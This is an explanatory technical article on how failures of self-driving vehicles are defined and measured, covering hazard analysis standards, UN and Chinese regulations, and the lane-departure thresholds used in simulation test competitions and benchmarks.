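# Defining system-level failures of self-driving vehicles: off-road driving and harm to people, vehicles and surroundings

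## What counts as a failure of a self-driving vehicle

A self-driving vehicle steers, brakes and accelerates without human supervision. The hardware and software that do this make up its automated driving system, or ADS. Developers test an ADS in simulators, on closed tracks and on public roads. In June 2026, a UN vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for such systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Both testers and regulators need a way to judge whether a vehicle failed during a drive.

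*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) states that a self-driving vehicle violates its safety requirements when it leaves the road or "causes harm to other vehicles, to the environment, or to people". Few would dispute this definition, but an engineer could not determine from it whether a vehicle had failed, even with a perfect recording of the position of every wheel and bystander throughout the drive.

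A car could count as having left the road when its centre crosses a line or when any part of its body does, and that line could be the lane marking or the edge of the tarmac. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) describes two checks that are easy to confuse. One measures how far the car is from the centreline of its route, and the other tests whether the car's footprint stays inside the drivable area. A car that straddles a lane marking along a wide, empty road fails the first check but passes the second.

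Harm is harder to define. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a crash in which another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi braked aggressively but hit the pedestrian too. After stopping, it lost track of the person and pulled over to the side of the road, dragging them underneath. Pulling over plainly caused harm. Whether the robotaxi also caused harm by hitting the person depends on what one expects of a driver in that position; Koopman and Widen think it could arguably have driven more defensively. Other incidents involve no contact. Emergency responders in San Francisco reported at least 55 incidents of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department's count later reached 74. Nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents hurt a person, so anyone scoring those drives has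 to decide whether delaying a fire engine counts as harm.

### Where the statement comes from

*Mind the Gap!* cites *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2020), whose central term is "misbehaviour". A neural network misbehaves in a test if its outputs cause the overall system to break that system's requirements. This definition includes an uncomfortable ride, such as one with jerky steering or weaving about the centreline. The 2020 paper considers only two misbehaviours, collisions and "out-of-bound episodes", because the public would hardly accept a car that could not stay in its lane and avoid collisions, and because researchers can define, observe and measure both events precisely in a simulator.

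The simulator ran on a game engine. To detect failures, the team approximated the car's body with a geometric mesh and had the engine report whatever the mesh touched. The program treated the car as on track if the mesh touched the road, and recorded either a crash or an out-of-bound episode if it touched anything else. This working definition of failure is much narrower than the wording of the sentence that cites it. It uses contact as a proxy for harm, so a scrape and a wreck would both count as crashes.

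The 2021 study could not fill the gap because its small-scale car drove alone on a closed track, where it could not hit anyone. Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, repeat the requirement to stay in lane and prevent collisions, but study only collisions. They count contact with pavements and poles as collisions, along with contact with pedestrians and other vehicles. Mounting the pavement therefore counts as leaving the road in one paper and as a collision in another.

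Other researchers have settled on much the same pair of events, though they agree only on the names. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a survey, lists the collision rate and the off-road rate among the most common measures, and notes that studies typically count incomplete routes as failures too.

### What is inside an automated driving system

*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual design of a self-driving car as a loop. A perception system uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to estimate where the car is relative to other vehicles and pedestrians. A path planner uses this estimate to make a short-term plan, and a tracking controller turns the plan into accelerator, brake and steering commands. The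 car moves, the sensors pick up the changed scene, and the loop repeats. Many designs also have a prediction module, which estimates where other road users will go next.

In this modular system, each module passes a readable result to the next, so engineers can write testable requirements for the modules as well as for the car. For example, Tuncali and colleagues write that the perception system should correctly classify another road user within one second of that road user becoming visible to the lidar. However, *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) treats system-level testing separately because some problems arise only when the modules work together.

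An end-to-end system uses a single trained network to turn sensor data into a driving path or a control command, with no separate modules in between. The lane-keeping networks in both Stocco papers learned to steer from camera images, each paired with the steering angle that a human driver chose at that moment. A driving function like this, whose behaviour comes from training data or rewards rather than from rules written by engineers, is called a learned controller. Modular systems also have learned parts, often for recognising objects, and these are hard to characterise. Tuncali and colleagues give the example of AlexNet, an image classifier with 60 million parameters and 1.2 million training images.

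With an end-to-end system, the tester can still compare the network's output with a human driver's. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) defines several such measures, the simplest being the average absolute difference between the predicted steering angle and an expert's. But it is hard to decide when a difference is a mistake. Stocco and colleagues argued in 2020 that nobody generally knows the best steering angle for a new situation, and that even if somebody did, it would be difficult to fix in advance how large a gap counts as an error. The 2019 preprint of the same paper gives the example of a 90-degree bend, where a network may choose one angle at 60 mph and half that angle at 30 mph. They concluded that it is more realistic to ask whether a sequence of inaccurate outputs makes the vehicle misbehave. That requires a closed-loop test, in which the controller's outputs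 move the car and so change the input it receives next.

Every ADS also has an operational design domain, or ODD, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its makers designed it. Koopman and Widen do not accept that being outside the ODD is enough to excuse a failure, such as a car built for dry motorways sliding off a snowy one. In older kinds of machine, a human operator keeps the machine within its limits, as a pilot does by avoiding extreme weather. A driverless car has no such person, so the ADS must refuse the trip or respond acceptably when conditions change unexpectedly, such as when heavy rain falls despite a sunny forecast. Often the response is to reach a stable, stopped state, which engineers have long called a minimal risk condition and some newer texts call a mitigated risk condition. On this view, continuing to drive outside the ODD is a safety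 problem even if the car stays on the road.

### Faults, errors, failures, hazards and harms

People use these words loosely, and much confusion about test results comes from sliding between them.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Component fault | A part of the vehicle or its software does not work as its makers intended | A loose connector cuts off the front camera |
| Model-level error | The neural network gives a wrong output on a single input | The network steers left on one image of a straight road |
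| System-level failure | The behaviour of the whole vehicle violates a safety requirement | The car runs off the outside of a bend |
| Hazard | Something could become a source of harm | The car brakes hard for no reason in dense traffic |
| Harm | Somebody or something suffers injury or damage | The driver behind cannot stop in time and breaks a wrist |

Each failure in the table can occur without the one above it, though sometimes one leads to the next.

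A model-level error might leave a car's heading one degree off. At 15 m/s, the car then drifts sideways by about 26 cm every second. A passenger wouldn't notice if the model's next few outputs steered it back, but if the errors continue in the same direction, the car is a metre out of place after four seconds. The individual errors may be equally small in both cases, so the two can be distinguished only by running the model in a closed loop.

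A vehicle can also fail when none of its parts is broken. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that drove into the back of a long articulated bus it was following. The system had detected both halves of the bus, but its tracking software disregarded the back half and tracked only the front. A vehicle can also create a hazard without failing in the ordinary sense. The robotaxis that blocked fire engines had often stopped to avoid the risk of a crash. Harm can also occur without any failure by the vehicle, as when a car waiting properly at a red light is hit from behind.

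The industry's safety standards differ on what counts as a hazard and as harm. ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, meaning a failure or behaviour that departs from the design intent. It counts only harm to people. ISO 21448 covers cases where the specification was incomplete or the technology inadequate, and it links the hazard to dangerous behaviour of the vehicle. UL 4600, a standard specific to autonomous vehicles, uses the term "loss", which also covers harm to animals, property and the environment. The sentence in *Mind the Gap!* lists other vehicles and the environment as well as people, so its "harm" is closer to loss in UL 4600 than to harm in ISO 26262.

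Design intent is difficult to apply to a learned controller. If nobody wrote down how the car should behave at a bend, it is hard to show that its behaviour departed from what was intended. This is a good reason to define failure by what the vehicle does on the road, but somebody must then state the requirement independently of the network and before looking at how the network drives.

### From a hazard to a failure rate

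To apply the general definition of failure, an evaluator has to name a hazard, write a requirement to prevent it, choose a quantity to measure, set a threshold, list the exceptions, decide whether a single run failed, and calculate the failure rate over many runs. The lane-keeping check in *When the Score Becomes the Target* is a short example.

The hazard in this case is a car wandering into the path of other traffic. A safety requirement is what the vehicle must or must not do for its risk to be acceptable, and here it would be that the car keeps to its lane. Neither the hazard nor the requirement can be measured directly, so the check uses the distance between the car and the centreline of its route, which the simulator computes at every time step. The threshold is 0.5 m.

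Under the exceptions, time spent in an intersection does not count, and outside intersections the car fails only if it stays beyond the threshold for two seconds. The program counts the steps beyond the threshold and resets the count to zero as soon as the car returns, but it pauses the count inside an intersection. A car that is too far out for 1.5 seconds before an intersection and for another half second after it therefore fails, though neither stretch would have been enough alone. A failure condition consists of the measure, the threshold and the exceptions, and changing any of them would change which drives count as failures.

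The procedure that applies the condition to a run and returns pass or fail is a test oracle. Evans, Soffa and Elbaum (2020), in *A Language for Autonomous Vehicles Testing Oracles*, studied openly available oracles for driving software and found four kinds of property that they need to express:

- something bad never happens, such as exceeding the speed limit;
- something good does happen, such as reaching the destination;
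- something is bad only if it lasts, such as driving on a line for more than three seconds;
- events come in a certain order, such as at least two seconds of braking before a collision.

The lane-keeping check depends on duration. Software can evaluate any of these checks, but choosing them is a separate problem. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the oracle problem as still open, with people needed to define what the oracle should accept.

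The choice of oracle can greatly change how many failures a test finds. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) reports 1,000 simulated drives with DriveFuzz, a tool that searches for traffic situations in which driving software fails. At least one oracle flagged a failure in 169 of them. The oracles gave 150 labels for running a red light, 76 for leaving the lane, 23 for a collision and 10 for getting stuck, and many drives received more than one. A tester who counted only collisions would have found about a seventh as many failed drives in the same recordings. The labels were not wholly reliable. A manual audit found 13 drives whose labels differed from the tool's own record, and marked 19 as uncertain.

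The last step is to calculate the failure rate. If a failure occurs in N of n test runs, the rate is N/n. This rate depends on which events count as failures. *When the Score Becomes the Target* counts road departures, but counts collisions only when the vehicle is at fault. Testers must also decide whether the rate is low enough. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies about how they decide that testing is sufficient. One stressed judging results against requirements fixed before the test campaign, while two others said they relied partly on engineering experience where the boundary was unclear. None reported a generally effective way to decide when a system is "safe enough".

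These decisions come up in ordinary driving. For example, a car 1.8 m wide might be travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) in a lane 3.5 m wide, with a parked van ahead and a pedestrian near the kerb.

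## From hazards to a list of safety requirements

The car in this example has 0.85 m between each side and the lane marking when it is centred in its lane. If a fault turns it three degrees off course, it drifts sideways at about 1 m/s and reaches the marking in less than a second. Before carmakers can set a threshold for the drift, they have to list leaving the lane as something the car must not do and decide how much effort to put into preventing it. They do both through a hazard analysis.

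### A hazard analysis for leaving the lane

ISO 26262 sets out the usual procedure. Engineers start with a function, here steering, and list the ways it could malfunction, such as making the vehicle leave its lane unintentionally. They then pair this hazard with the situations where it could arise, because the harm it causes can range from none to death depending on the road.

The engineers rate each pairing on three scales, summarised in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026). Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive). Exposure is the probability of being in the situation, from E1 (very low) to E4 (high). Controllability is how easily the people involved could still prevent the harm, from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or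 impossible to control).

A table in the standard converts the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. The levels run from A to D, and D requires the strictest development and checking. Adding the three digits gives the same result as the table, as long as neither severity nor controllability is zero: 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower is QM, for "quality management", which means the carmaker's ordinary quality processes are enough.

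An analyst might rate leaving the lane as follows:

| Situation | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 km/h with oncoming traffic, attentive driver at the wheel | S3 | E4 | C2 | C |
| 72 km/h with oncoming traffic, nobody at the wheel | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| Slow traffic jam, nobody at the wheel | S1 | E3 | C3 | A |
| Road beside an unfenced drop, nobody at the wheel | S3 | E1 | C3 | A |

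Removing the driver raises the ASIL from C to D, although the steering is the same. An attentive driver can often steer back, but without one, only the oncoming drivers could prevent a crash. Koopman and Widen call controllability potentially problematic for uncrewed vehicles. If nearly every hazard is rated C3 for controllability, the scale no longer helps engineers tell hazards apart.

The unfenced drop gets only an A because the car is rarely near one. Exposure ratings therefore depend on how the analyst divides the situations. Splitting one common situation into many rare ones would lower the level of each, even though the road is as dangerous as before.

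The engineers then write a safety goal, such as "the ADS must prevent the vehicle from leaving its lane unintentionally". The goal takes the highest level among the situations it covers, which is D in this case. They derive requirements for individual parts from this goal. For example, a monitor might have to detect a wrong steering command and correct the car's course before the car reaches the lane marking. With a three-degree error, the monitor would have less than a second to do both.

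ISO 26262 bases severity only on harm to people, so an event in which a car drifts off the road and knocks down a garden wall without hurting anyone would be rated S0 and get no integrity level, however often it happened.

### Hazards without a fault

A car can also leave its lane when every part works as designed. Low sun may hide a lane marking from the camera, or a road crew may have painted temporary lines that the specification does not cover. In ISO 21448, the camera's limited ability to detect markings in low sun is a performance insufficiency, and the omission of temporary lines from the specification is an insufficiency of specification. The low sun and the temporary lines are triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour.

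Engineers following ISO 21448 look for triggering conditions and keep testing until they judge that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptable. Koopman and Widen doubt that engineers can always reach this point before release. There may be very many dangerous situations that are each extremely rare, so vehicles would keep encountering new ones after they go on sale. The standard provides for later improvements but is still based on the assumption that the vehicle is acceptably safe at release.

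Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chipmaker Qualcomm, show how analyses under the two standards can reach different conclusions about the same function. They analysed a driver-assistance feature that lets people take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads, such as divided highways with clear markings. If the perception software wrongly judges a road suitable, drivers may let go where they still need to steer. Under ISO 26262, the team rated unintended activation as QM because the driver remains responsible for the car. Under ISO 21448, they rated the hazard S2 and C2, so they had to assess the remaining risk. They identified a flaw in what the network had learned as a possible cause, and added a requirement for diverse sensing methods to keep the feature within its ODD. The ISO 26262 analysis alone would not have led to this requirement. The example assumes that the remaining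 risk was too high, so it illustrates the gap between the standards but doesn't measure how often that gap matters.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers machine learning in road vehicles and extends safety requirements to a network's training data and testing. For a lane-keeping network, engineers might require enough training images of worn markings, wet roads and low sun, and set an error limit for each condition. These requirements apply only to the network, so meeting them does not rule out a system-level failure.

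ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives guidance on designing and validating a whole ADS. It covers Level 3 systems, which may ask a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which must be able to reach a safe stop on their own. It is broader than the other three standards because it addresses faults, insufficiencies and cybersecurity together in one safety argument for the vehicle.

### A wider definition of safety

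ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO 26262 leaves the meaning of "unreasonable" to "valid societal moral concepts". Koopman and Widen argue that this definition is too narrow for vehicles without drivers. They write that, in practice, carmakers examine one hazard at a time and consider the vehicle safe once no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to add up the risks or to study how unrelated hazards interact.

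Adding up the risks would not fully answer the objection. Koopman and Widen imagine a technology that halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. If 100 people died each year before, including 20 pedestrians, then 50 would die afterwards, including 40 pedestrians. Many people would reject the change even though the total risk had fallen. Koopman and Widen also discuss a driving system that was recalled in the US because its makers had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. They think people would see a machine built to break traffic law as an unreasonable risk, even if a study found that rolling stops prevented rear-end collisions.

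They propose defining safety as meeting a set of constraints, one of which is the absence of unreasonable risk. Their definition of a loss adds damage to the vehicle itself and "negative societal externalities" to the losses listed in UL 4600. It also includes patterns of losses, such as crashes concentrated in a poor district, and counts losses regardless of who was to blame.

Some constraints would be easier to test than the risks they address. One example is a rule that the car must pull out of the travel lanes when a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, whatever collision risk the software estimates. A tester can check this from a recording, without working out how a delay affected someone waiting for help.

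The older definition has the advantage of giving engineers a task they can finish. A steering supplier can estimate how a fault might injure someone, but cannot calculate whether robotaxis will draw passengers away from safer buses and trains, which Koopman and Widen include among their safety problems. Because the older definition refers to moral concepts, it can also be read as treating the pedestrian deaths as unreasonable. Koopman and Widen reply that companies wanting cheap compliance will choose the narrowest reading, and that a standard should state what it means. They accept that ISO 26262 might keep narrower terms if design teams can still use wider ones. It seems sensible for suppliers to analyse injuries from faults in their parts, and for the company that puts the vehicle on the road to be responsible for blocked fire engines as well.

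### The UN rules

UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 kept the older test. Manufacturers must show that their ADS poses no unreasonable risk and that it drives at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. The two texts have the same technical content but belong to different international agreements.

Draft guidance for the rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), divides driving performance into nominal, critical and failure situations. For lane keeping, a nominal situation could be an ordinary bend, a critical situation could be a pedestrian stepping out, and a failure situation could be losing a camera halfway round the bend. The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, a set of company processes for finding and controlling risks throughout the life of the ADS. Once the vehicle is on sale, the manufacturer must monitor its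 performance and report certain events to the authorities.

The safety case consists of claims about the vehicle, arguments for the claims and evidence for the arguments. For example, the manufacturer might claim that its car stays in its lane in heavy rain, argue that the perception system can still find the lane markings, and support that argument with simulations and road tests. According to Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog, the authorities review the case and audit the manufacturer's choice of scenarios.

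These requirements have few fixed tests. According to minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the UN forum that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Manufacturers therefore choose many of the measures and thresholds themselves, and two manufacturers could set different limits for the same drift.

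The forum voted on both texts on 24 June 2026, but Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In a notification dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) still calls it a draft. The regulation will count as adopted and enter into force six months later, on 30 January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the 1958 Agreement object. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports 62 parties, so 13 objections would block it. UN News had expected the regulation to enter into force about a month after the vote, which conflicts with the notification. A country that applies the regulation must recognise approvals granted by the others that do.

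The June vote established GTR No. 26 under the 1998 Agreement, whose members include the United States, Canada and China. The regulation has no direct force in any country. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency, each member should now start a process to bring all or part of the GTR into its own rules. A country that decides it cannot do so must explain why in writing.

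### China's mandatory standard

China approved its own mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026, and the industry ministry announced it in early August. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. The standard covers Level 3 and Level 4 cars, buses and lorries, but not automated parking.

It shares the two general tests of the UN rules, and inspectors likewise examine the company's safety processes and safety file. Independent laboratories then carry out confirmatory tests on tracks, on roads and in simulation, according to the Beijing newspaper report *自动驾驶系统研发验证过程中须开展道路试验* (北京青年报, 2026). The ministry says a unified set of standard test scenarios is one of the main additions to the GTR.

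In *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*, 唐 (2026) interviewed Sun Hang, one of the drafters, for the news agency Xinhua. Sun gave electric bicycles as an example of a test scenario chosen for Chinese roads. A Level 3 system must also check that the driver is in the seat and wearing a seat belt. At least every 30 seconds, it must judge whether the driver is fit to take over, based on at least two signs, such as closed eyes or a lowered head. An engineer could turn this requirement into a failure condition almost word for word, unlike "competent and careful".

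The claim that China's standard is more detailed comes mainly from the ministry and people who worked on the standard, though these examples support it. More detail does not guarantee more safety. A system could meet the 30-second limit and still be slow to notice that a driver has fallen asleep, since a car moving at 20 m/s travels 600 m in that time.

### Fixed tests and safety cases

A fixed test applies the same threshold to every manufacturer, and another laboratory can repeat it. It also makes a bad result harder for the manufacturer to dispute. But it covers only the situations its designers chose, and developers can tune a vehicle to pass. This is a particular problem for learned controllers. If developers train a network on the published scenarios, the regulator may learn little from a pass about how the vehicle will drive in other situations.

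A safety case can cover any hazard its authors think of, including those specific to a new design. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators supported this flexibility in its comments on the draft GTR, preferring performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones (AAMVA, 2026). The drawback is that the manufacturer chooses what to claim. Koopman and Widen point out that under UL 4600, whoever creates the safety case also defines what "safe" means. An assessor then has to notice what the manufacturer left out, which is harder than checking a number against a limit.

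China's combination of fixed tests and a safety case looks stronger than either alone. The tests can reject a vehicle that lacks basic skills, and the safety case has to cover the far larger number of situations that no laboratory will stage. The manufacturer should still set measurable failure conditions before the tests, or it could choose a lane-keeping limit that its car has already met.

### How the list goes wrong

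The most serious mistake is to leave out a hazard, because nobody will then write a test for it. Hazard analyses usually consider one vehicle at a time, and a single robotaxi stopped in the street may look like a minor problem. Koopman and Widen describe a mass stranding of robotaxis in San Francisco. Reports attributed it to a concert overloading the mobile phone network, though the concert was not on the street where the cars stopped. The hazard came from many cars stopping at once for the same reason. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed adding a recovery plan for such fleet-level failures to the UN rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

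For other listed requirements, testers have nothing to measure. The United Kingdom reported the same month that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 had no matching assessment, and some assessments had no matching requirement. It also found that the rules did not define "area of operation" and that their definition of "critical occurrence" was logically inconsistent. Drafters will discuss the mismatch in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026.

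Even the goal of not leaving the lane "unintentionally" is hard to test. In a modular system, a tester can compare the planned path with the car's movement. An end-to-end network that outputs only steering commands has no planned path to compare, so the tester would need external evidence that crossing the line was justified, such as an obstacle in the lane. Japan has proposed reviewing how the UN rules should treat end-to-end systems, citing the limited visibility of their decisions.

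Requirements can also contradict each other. A user should be able to switch off the ADS, but the ADS should not hand control to someone who is unfit to drive. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group warned in October that readers could take the UN text to mean the ADS must start handing over whenever the user asks. They proposed that systems that rely on a person to take over should start only if they judge that person available.

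The Chinese standard avoids one conflict by ranking the places where a vehicle may stop. A Level 3 vehicle that has to stop should aim for the roadside, clear of traffic. It may stop in its lane only if a severe failure makes reaching the roadside unsafe.

The requirements for the car approaching the parked van need a similar ranking. Suppose the van takes up 1.2 m of the 3.5 m lane. A 1.8 m wide car can fit in the remaining 2.3 m with half a metre to spare. To pass the van with a metre of clearance, it has to cross the opposite lane marking by half a metre. If the list requires the car to stay in its lane, keep a metre of clearance and not block traffic, the car will break at least one requirement whatever it does, so the list must state which one it may break and when.

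## Defining off-road driving

Tests for off-road driving differ in the line from which they measure the car's position, the boundary the car must not cross, and how much of the car has to cross it. They also differ in how long the car has to stay across the boundary and whether a car that steers back has still failed.

### Measuring the car's position

The usual measure is the cross-track error, the sideways distance between the vehicle's centre and the line it should follow. For the 1.8 m wide car in the 3.5 m lane, that line is the middle of the lane. If the car stays parallel to the lane, its edge reaches the marking at a cross-track error of 0.85 m. Half of the car is outside the lane at 1.75 m, and all of it at 2.65 m.

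Suppose the car drifts out to 1.2 m and then comes back. At the worst moment, 35 cm of its width, or about 19%, is over the line. The drive fails if no part of the car may leave the lane, but passes if failure requires half or all of the car to be outside.

Cars rarely leave a lane exactly parallel to it. If a 4.5 m long car points three degrees towards the lane marking, its front corner reaches the marking at a cross-track error of about 0.73 m, 12 cm less than if the car were parallel. A test that uses the car's whole outline accounts for this, but it needs the car's heading and dimensions as well as its position.

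The reference line can introduce errors too. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco and colleagues placed 22 waypoints by hand along the centre of their virtual track, and the simulator measured the car's distance from the straight segment between the two nearest waypoints. These segments cut across bends, so a car exactly in the middle of its lane can appear off-centre. With waypoints 10 m apart on a bend of 50 m radius, the error would be 25 cm halfway between two waypoints.

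### Choosing the boundary

On a two-lane road with right-hand traffic, a car that drifts right ends up on the verge, and one that drifts left enters the oncoming lane. Whether both count as leaving the road depends on which boundary the definition uses.

The car in *Mind the Gap!* followed the middle of a two-lane track as if the track were a single lane. It failed when its cross-track error, the distance from its centre to the middle of the track, exceeded 2.22 simulator units, which is half the track's width. About half of its body was then outside the track. The lane borders were 2 units from the middle. On the physical model car, a neural network estimated the cross-track error from camera images. When the car was on the outer border, this estimate was wrong by 0.26 units on average. That is more than the 0.22 units between the border and the threshold, so some verdicts near the edge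 could have been wrong.

The SBFT competitions, named after a workshop on search-based and fuzz testing, use the lane as the boundary. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023) describes how teams enter programs that generate virtual roads, searching for ones on which a driving agent leaves the right-hand lane. The roads are flat, with two lanes and grass on both sides. A car that moves entirely into the left lane is still on the tarmac, but it is out of bounds, just like a car on the grass. The competitions therefore count lane departures, only some of which are off-road driving in the ordinary sense.

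Benchmarks with detailed maps often check whether the car stays in the drivable area, which covers every surface meant for cars, including junctions and the oncoming lane. nuPlan, a benchmark for planning software, fails a drive if any corner of the car is more than 30 cm outside this area. If the example road has no paved shoulder, a 1.2 m drift to the right puts the car's corners 35 cm beyond the tarmac, so the drive fails. The same drift to the left passes because the oncoming lane counts as drivable, so nuPlan needs a separate check for driving against the traffic. The public leaderboard for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, is more lenient. It doesn't count off-road stretches towards the share of the route completed.

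### How much of the car must be outside

The SBFT organisers set a tolerance, the share of the car that may be outside the lane before the drive fails. For the example car, a tolerance *s* corresponds to a cross-track error of 0.85 + 1.8*s* metres.

In 2023, they tested two drivers with different tolerances. BeamNG.AI, a rule-based driver that is given the shape of the whole road in advance, had a tolerance of 0.85. Dave-2, a neural network that steers from camera images, had a tolerance of 0.10. For the example car, these correspond to 2.38 m and 1.03 m, so the 1.2 m drift would count as a failure for Dave-2 but not for BeamNG.AI.

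BeamNG.AI could drive at up to 70 km/h and Dave-2 at only 25 km/h, and the contest organisers lowered Dave-2's tolerance to trigger failures. This is reasonable for ranking test generators, because the contest would have no winner if no generator found a failure, but it does not give a limit for safe driving.

Biagiola and Klikovits (2024), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2024*, kept both settings. One entry, OptAngle, found an average of 167 failing roads per run for BeamNG.AI and 3 for Dave-2. These figures cannot show which driver is better, because Dave-2 had the advantage of a lower speed but was held to a stricter tolerance.

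Many of OptAngle's failures also resembled one another, and a long list of failing roads may come from a few weaknesses in the driver. The competition's organisers scored entries on diversity, using features such as the sharpest bend and the variation in steering within 30 m of each departure. A rival program, CRAG, found only 41 failing roads per run for BeamNG.AI, but they were more varied, and CRAG won.

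Birchler, Kehrer and colleagues (2024) published 32,580 simulated drives in *SensoDat*, using a tolerance of 0.5. They chose this value to get a "fairly balanced dataset" of passes and failures, so the 39% failure rate (12,654 failures and 19,926 passes) partly reflects that aim.

Later competitions reused these verdicts. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) had five programs pick out the tests most likely to fail. In 2026, the task was to put the tests in an order that reveals failures early. *SBFT Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) received one entry, which failed to produce an ordering for about 86% of the test suites. *ICST Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Starace and colleagues, 2026) received four. The best of them, RoadFury, scored 0.80 on average for finding failures early, against 0.50 for a random order. RoadFury is good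 at predicting which roads will put half of the car outside its lane, but nobody has shown that it would do as well with a stricter limit.

Thresholds can also change as researchers copy them. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) gives the 2023 competition's limit as 95% of the car outside the lane at any time, but the competition's report gives 85%. For the example car, the difference is 18 cm.

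In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) based their limit on safety. They recorded the car's greatest distance from the centre of its lane and, on experts' advice, accepted anything below about 1 m. Their exact limit works out at 1.05 m.

| Failure condition | Cross-track error at which the example car fails | Drift to 1.2 m |
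|---|---|---|
| Any part of the car outside the lane | 0.85 m | Fails |
| 10% outside, the SBFT limit for Dave-2 | 1.03 m | Fails |
| Distance limit of Ul Haq and colleagues | 1.05 m | Fails |
| Half outside, the SensoDat limit | 1.75 m | Passes |
| 85% outside, the SBFT limit for BeamNG.AI | 2.38 m | Passes |
| All of the car outside | 2.65 m | Passes |

The looser limits are unsuitable for a road with oncoming traffic. If an oncoming car of the same width is centred in its own 3.5 m lane, the two cars touch when the first has a cross-track error of 1.7 m. A test that requires half of the car to be outside its lane would not detect a departure until the error reached 1.75 m. On the side facing oncoming traffic, a better starting point is to count any part of the body over the line as a departure, with a small allowance for measurement error. On the other side, a wide paved shoulder might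 justify a looser limit.

### Duration and recovery

A car may touch a marking for a tenth of a second, or appear to because of a noisy position estimate. Requiring the departure to last for some time removes such cases, but it can also let a real departure grow before it counts as a failure. If the example car drifts outwards at 1 m/s and the rule requires two seconds over the line, the car's cross-track error will reach 2.85 m before the rule counts a failure, and the whole car will be outside the lane. A rule with a delay therefore needs a second, wider limit that applies immediately.

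A car can also pass a test only because the road is short. Ul Haq and colleagues found two such drives, in which the cars had reached about 1.00 m and 1.04 m from the centre, just under the limit, and would have drifted further on a longer road. A tester should treat a drive that ends while the car is drifting as unfinished.

Some tests also distinguish cars that return to the road from cars that don't. *Mind the Gap!* calls it an "out-of-bound" failure when a car leaves the track, steers back and completes the lap, and an "out-of-track" failure when the car cannot get back.

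Stocco and colleagues ran DAVE-2 for 95 simulated laps with noise, blur, fog and other disturbances added to its camera images. It completed 38 laps without leaving the track, left and recovered in 16, and left without recovering in 41. The failure rate is 60% if every departure counts, but 43% if only those without recovery do.

Recovery on an empty track is weak evidence of safety because the car has nothing to hit while it is off the road. *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing* (Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella, 2021) uses a simulated road beside a lake, where a car that strays may fall into the water. A car could recover from a steering error on the empty track but not from the same error beside the lake. A safer definition counts every unpermitted departure as a failure and uses recovery only to grade its severity.

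*Mind the Gap!* has such a grading. It divides the track into five sectors, numbered 0 to 4 from the start, and gives each lap a severity score:

- 0 if the car stays on the track;
- 1 + (5 − sector) if it leaves and recovers;
- 10 + (5 − sector) if it leaves and does not recover.

Since 5 − sector runs from 5 down to 1, recoverable departures score between 2 and 6, and unrecoverable ones between 11 and 15. Every unrecoverable departure scores higher than every recoverable one, which seems right. Within each group, an earlier departure scores higher because it suggests the network drives worse.

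This score measures driving ability more than danger. Speed, distance from the track and what lies beside it don't affect the score. On a closed loop, moving the start line would change the score for the same mistake at the same bend. Averages are also hard to interpret. DAVE-2's average severity over the 95 laps was 6.0, the score for a recoverable departure in the first sector, but most laps either had no failure or ended off the track.

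### Permitted exits

Leaving the lane or the road is sometimes correct. A car may have to pull over for a fire engine, stop at the roadside after a fault, turn into a driveway, or swerve onto an empty verge to avoid a child. A test without exceptions would penalise all of these, and training a car to pass it would discourage behaviour that the safety requirements call for.

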